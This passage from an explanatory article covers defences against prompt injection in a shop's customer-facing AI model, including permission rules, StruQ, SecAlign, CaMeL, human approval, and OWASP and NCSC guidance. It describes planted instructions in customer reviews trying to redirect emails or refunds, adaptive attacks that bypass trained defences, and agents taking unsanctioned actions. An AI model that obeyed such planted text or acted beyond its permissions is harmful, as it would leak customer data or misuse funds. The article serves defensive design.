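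In the shop, this rule would mean that once a customer review enters the prompt, the software switches off refunds and access to other people's orders. This would inconvenience customers who ask for reviews and a refund in one message, because they would need two separate steps. The software also needs to check permissions at every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical support agent that checks them only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using the old approvals to reach customers' accounts.

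### Models trained to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the answering model to ignore commands in retrieved text. StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses reserved markers to separate the instructions in a prompt from the data. Software removes any such markers from the retrieved text so that an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer does not follow it.

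SecAlign, from an overlapping team later the same year, trains the model on pairs of answers to such examples. One answer does what the user asked, the other obeys the planted instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first. SecAlign's developers reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in training, and little loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

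Later evidence is less favourable. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences, including StruQ and a version of SecAlign that Meta released in 2025. David C advises caution more generally because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training can make the model treat them differently most of the time, but it can't enforce the difference the way a database can.

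This kind of training adds almost no delay to an answer, so an operator choosing a model has good reason to prefer one that has it. Adding it afterwards requires access to the model's weights and a new round of training for each new model, which rules it out for most users of hosted services. The training can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. If staff write on a policy page that the assistant should always mention the restocking fee, a model that ignores every instruction in retrieved text will ignore that one too, and the shop would have to move such rules into the developer's instructions.

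### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, relies on the system's design instead of the model's judgement. Suppose a customer writes, "Find the deadline for returning my headphones and email it to me." One model receives only this request and writes a short program that looks up the policy, extracts the deadline, gets the customer's address from the account, and sends the email. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts the deadline from the retrieved pages. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against rules set in advance.

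An instruction in a retrieved review can therefore mislead the second model about the deadline, but it cannot add a step to the program. If the review supplies a different email address, a rule can forbid sending private data to an address that came from a review. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't weaken it.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens on a typical task. These results come from early-2025 models, so newer ones may complete more. Someone also has to write the rules, and the design is awkward for requests whose steps depend on the text, such as "do what the set-up guide says". CaMeL offers little to an assistant that only answers questions, because there are no consequential steps to protect and the answer still comes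 from a model that has processed the untrusted text.

### Human approval, and answers that are simply false

Where the model can spend money or send messages, a person can approve each consequential action before it happens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model may all be misled by the same text, so approval by several of them is weaker than the number of approvals suggests.

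If a person needs one minute to approve each refund, 200 refunds a day take more than three hours, and the reviewer may check them less carefully after approving many in a row. Requiring approval only for unusual or large refunds keeps the workload manageable. The approval screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the pending transaction, because a model that has accepted a hostile instruction may also describe the action misleadingly.

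Restricting an assistant's actions does not prevent false answers. An assistant with no tools can still tell a customer that the deadline is 60 days when it is 14, and she will act on it. The shop has to protect against this by controlling sources, comparing passages, and showing the customer the page that the answer is based on. For the most important facts, such as this deadline, the shop could take the value directly from a database field that only staff can edit.

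This risk may get less attention than it should. To compile its 2026 list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with an analysis of 7,714 recorded incidents. According to Invicti, which sells security-testing software, misinformation ranked near the top in the incident analysis, even though voters placed it near the bottom. Most of those incidents presumably involved ordinary model errors rather than planted documents, but a customer given the wrong deadline suffers the same harm either way.

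### What official guidance says about filters

OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in the new list it published in August. Invicti quotes the list's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the prompt injection entry advises designers to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach.

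Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. It stays first because the vote counts for three quarters of the ranking. OWASP says few successful injections reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it or victims failed to notice, so it is weak evidence that current filters work.

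Vector and embedding weaknesses, the entry that deals most directly with retrieval, fell from eighth place to ninth. Its scope did not change, so the 2025 advice on permissions and separate datasets is still a fair guide.

The British advice is similar. David C lists detectors among the active areas of research, but he warns against blocking text that contains known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces the risk. He thinks designers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the language model that constrain what the system can do. The May 2026 guidance that the NCSC wrote with its Australian and other partners recommends injection filters, but it describes input controls of this kind as able to "partially mitigate" common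 risks.

In August 2026, the NCSC added interim advice for organisations that run AI agents, after several incidents in which models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warned against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommended blocking network connections by default where possible, issuing short-lived credentials limited to the task, and keeping a way to stop an agent immediately.

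This advice is mainly for systems that can act, and an operator whose assistant only answers questions can skip much of it. David C's last test applies to both kinds of system. He writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, the system may not be a good use for a language model.
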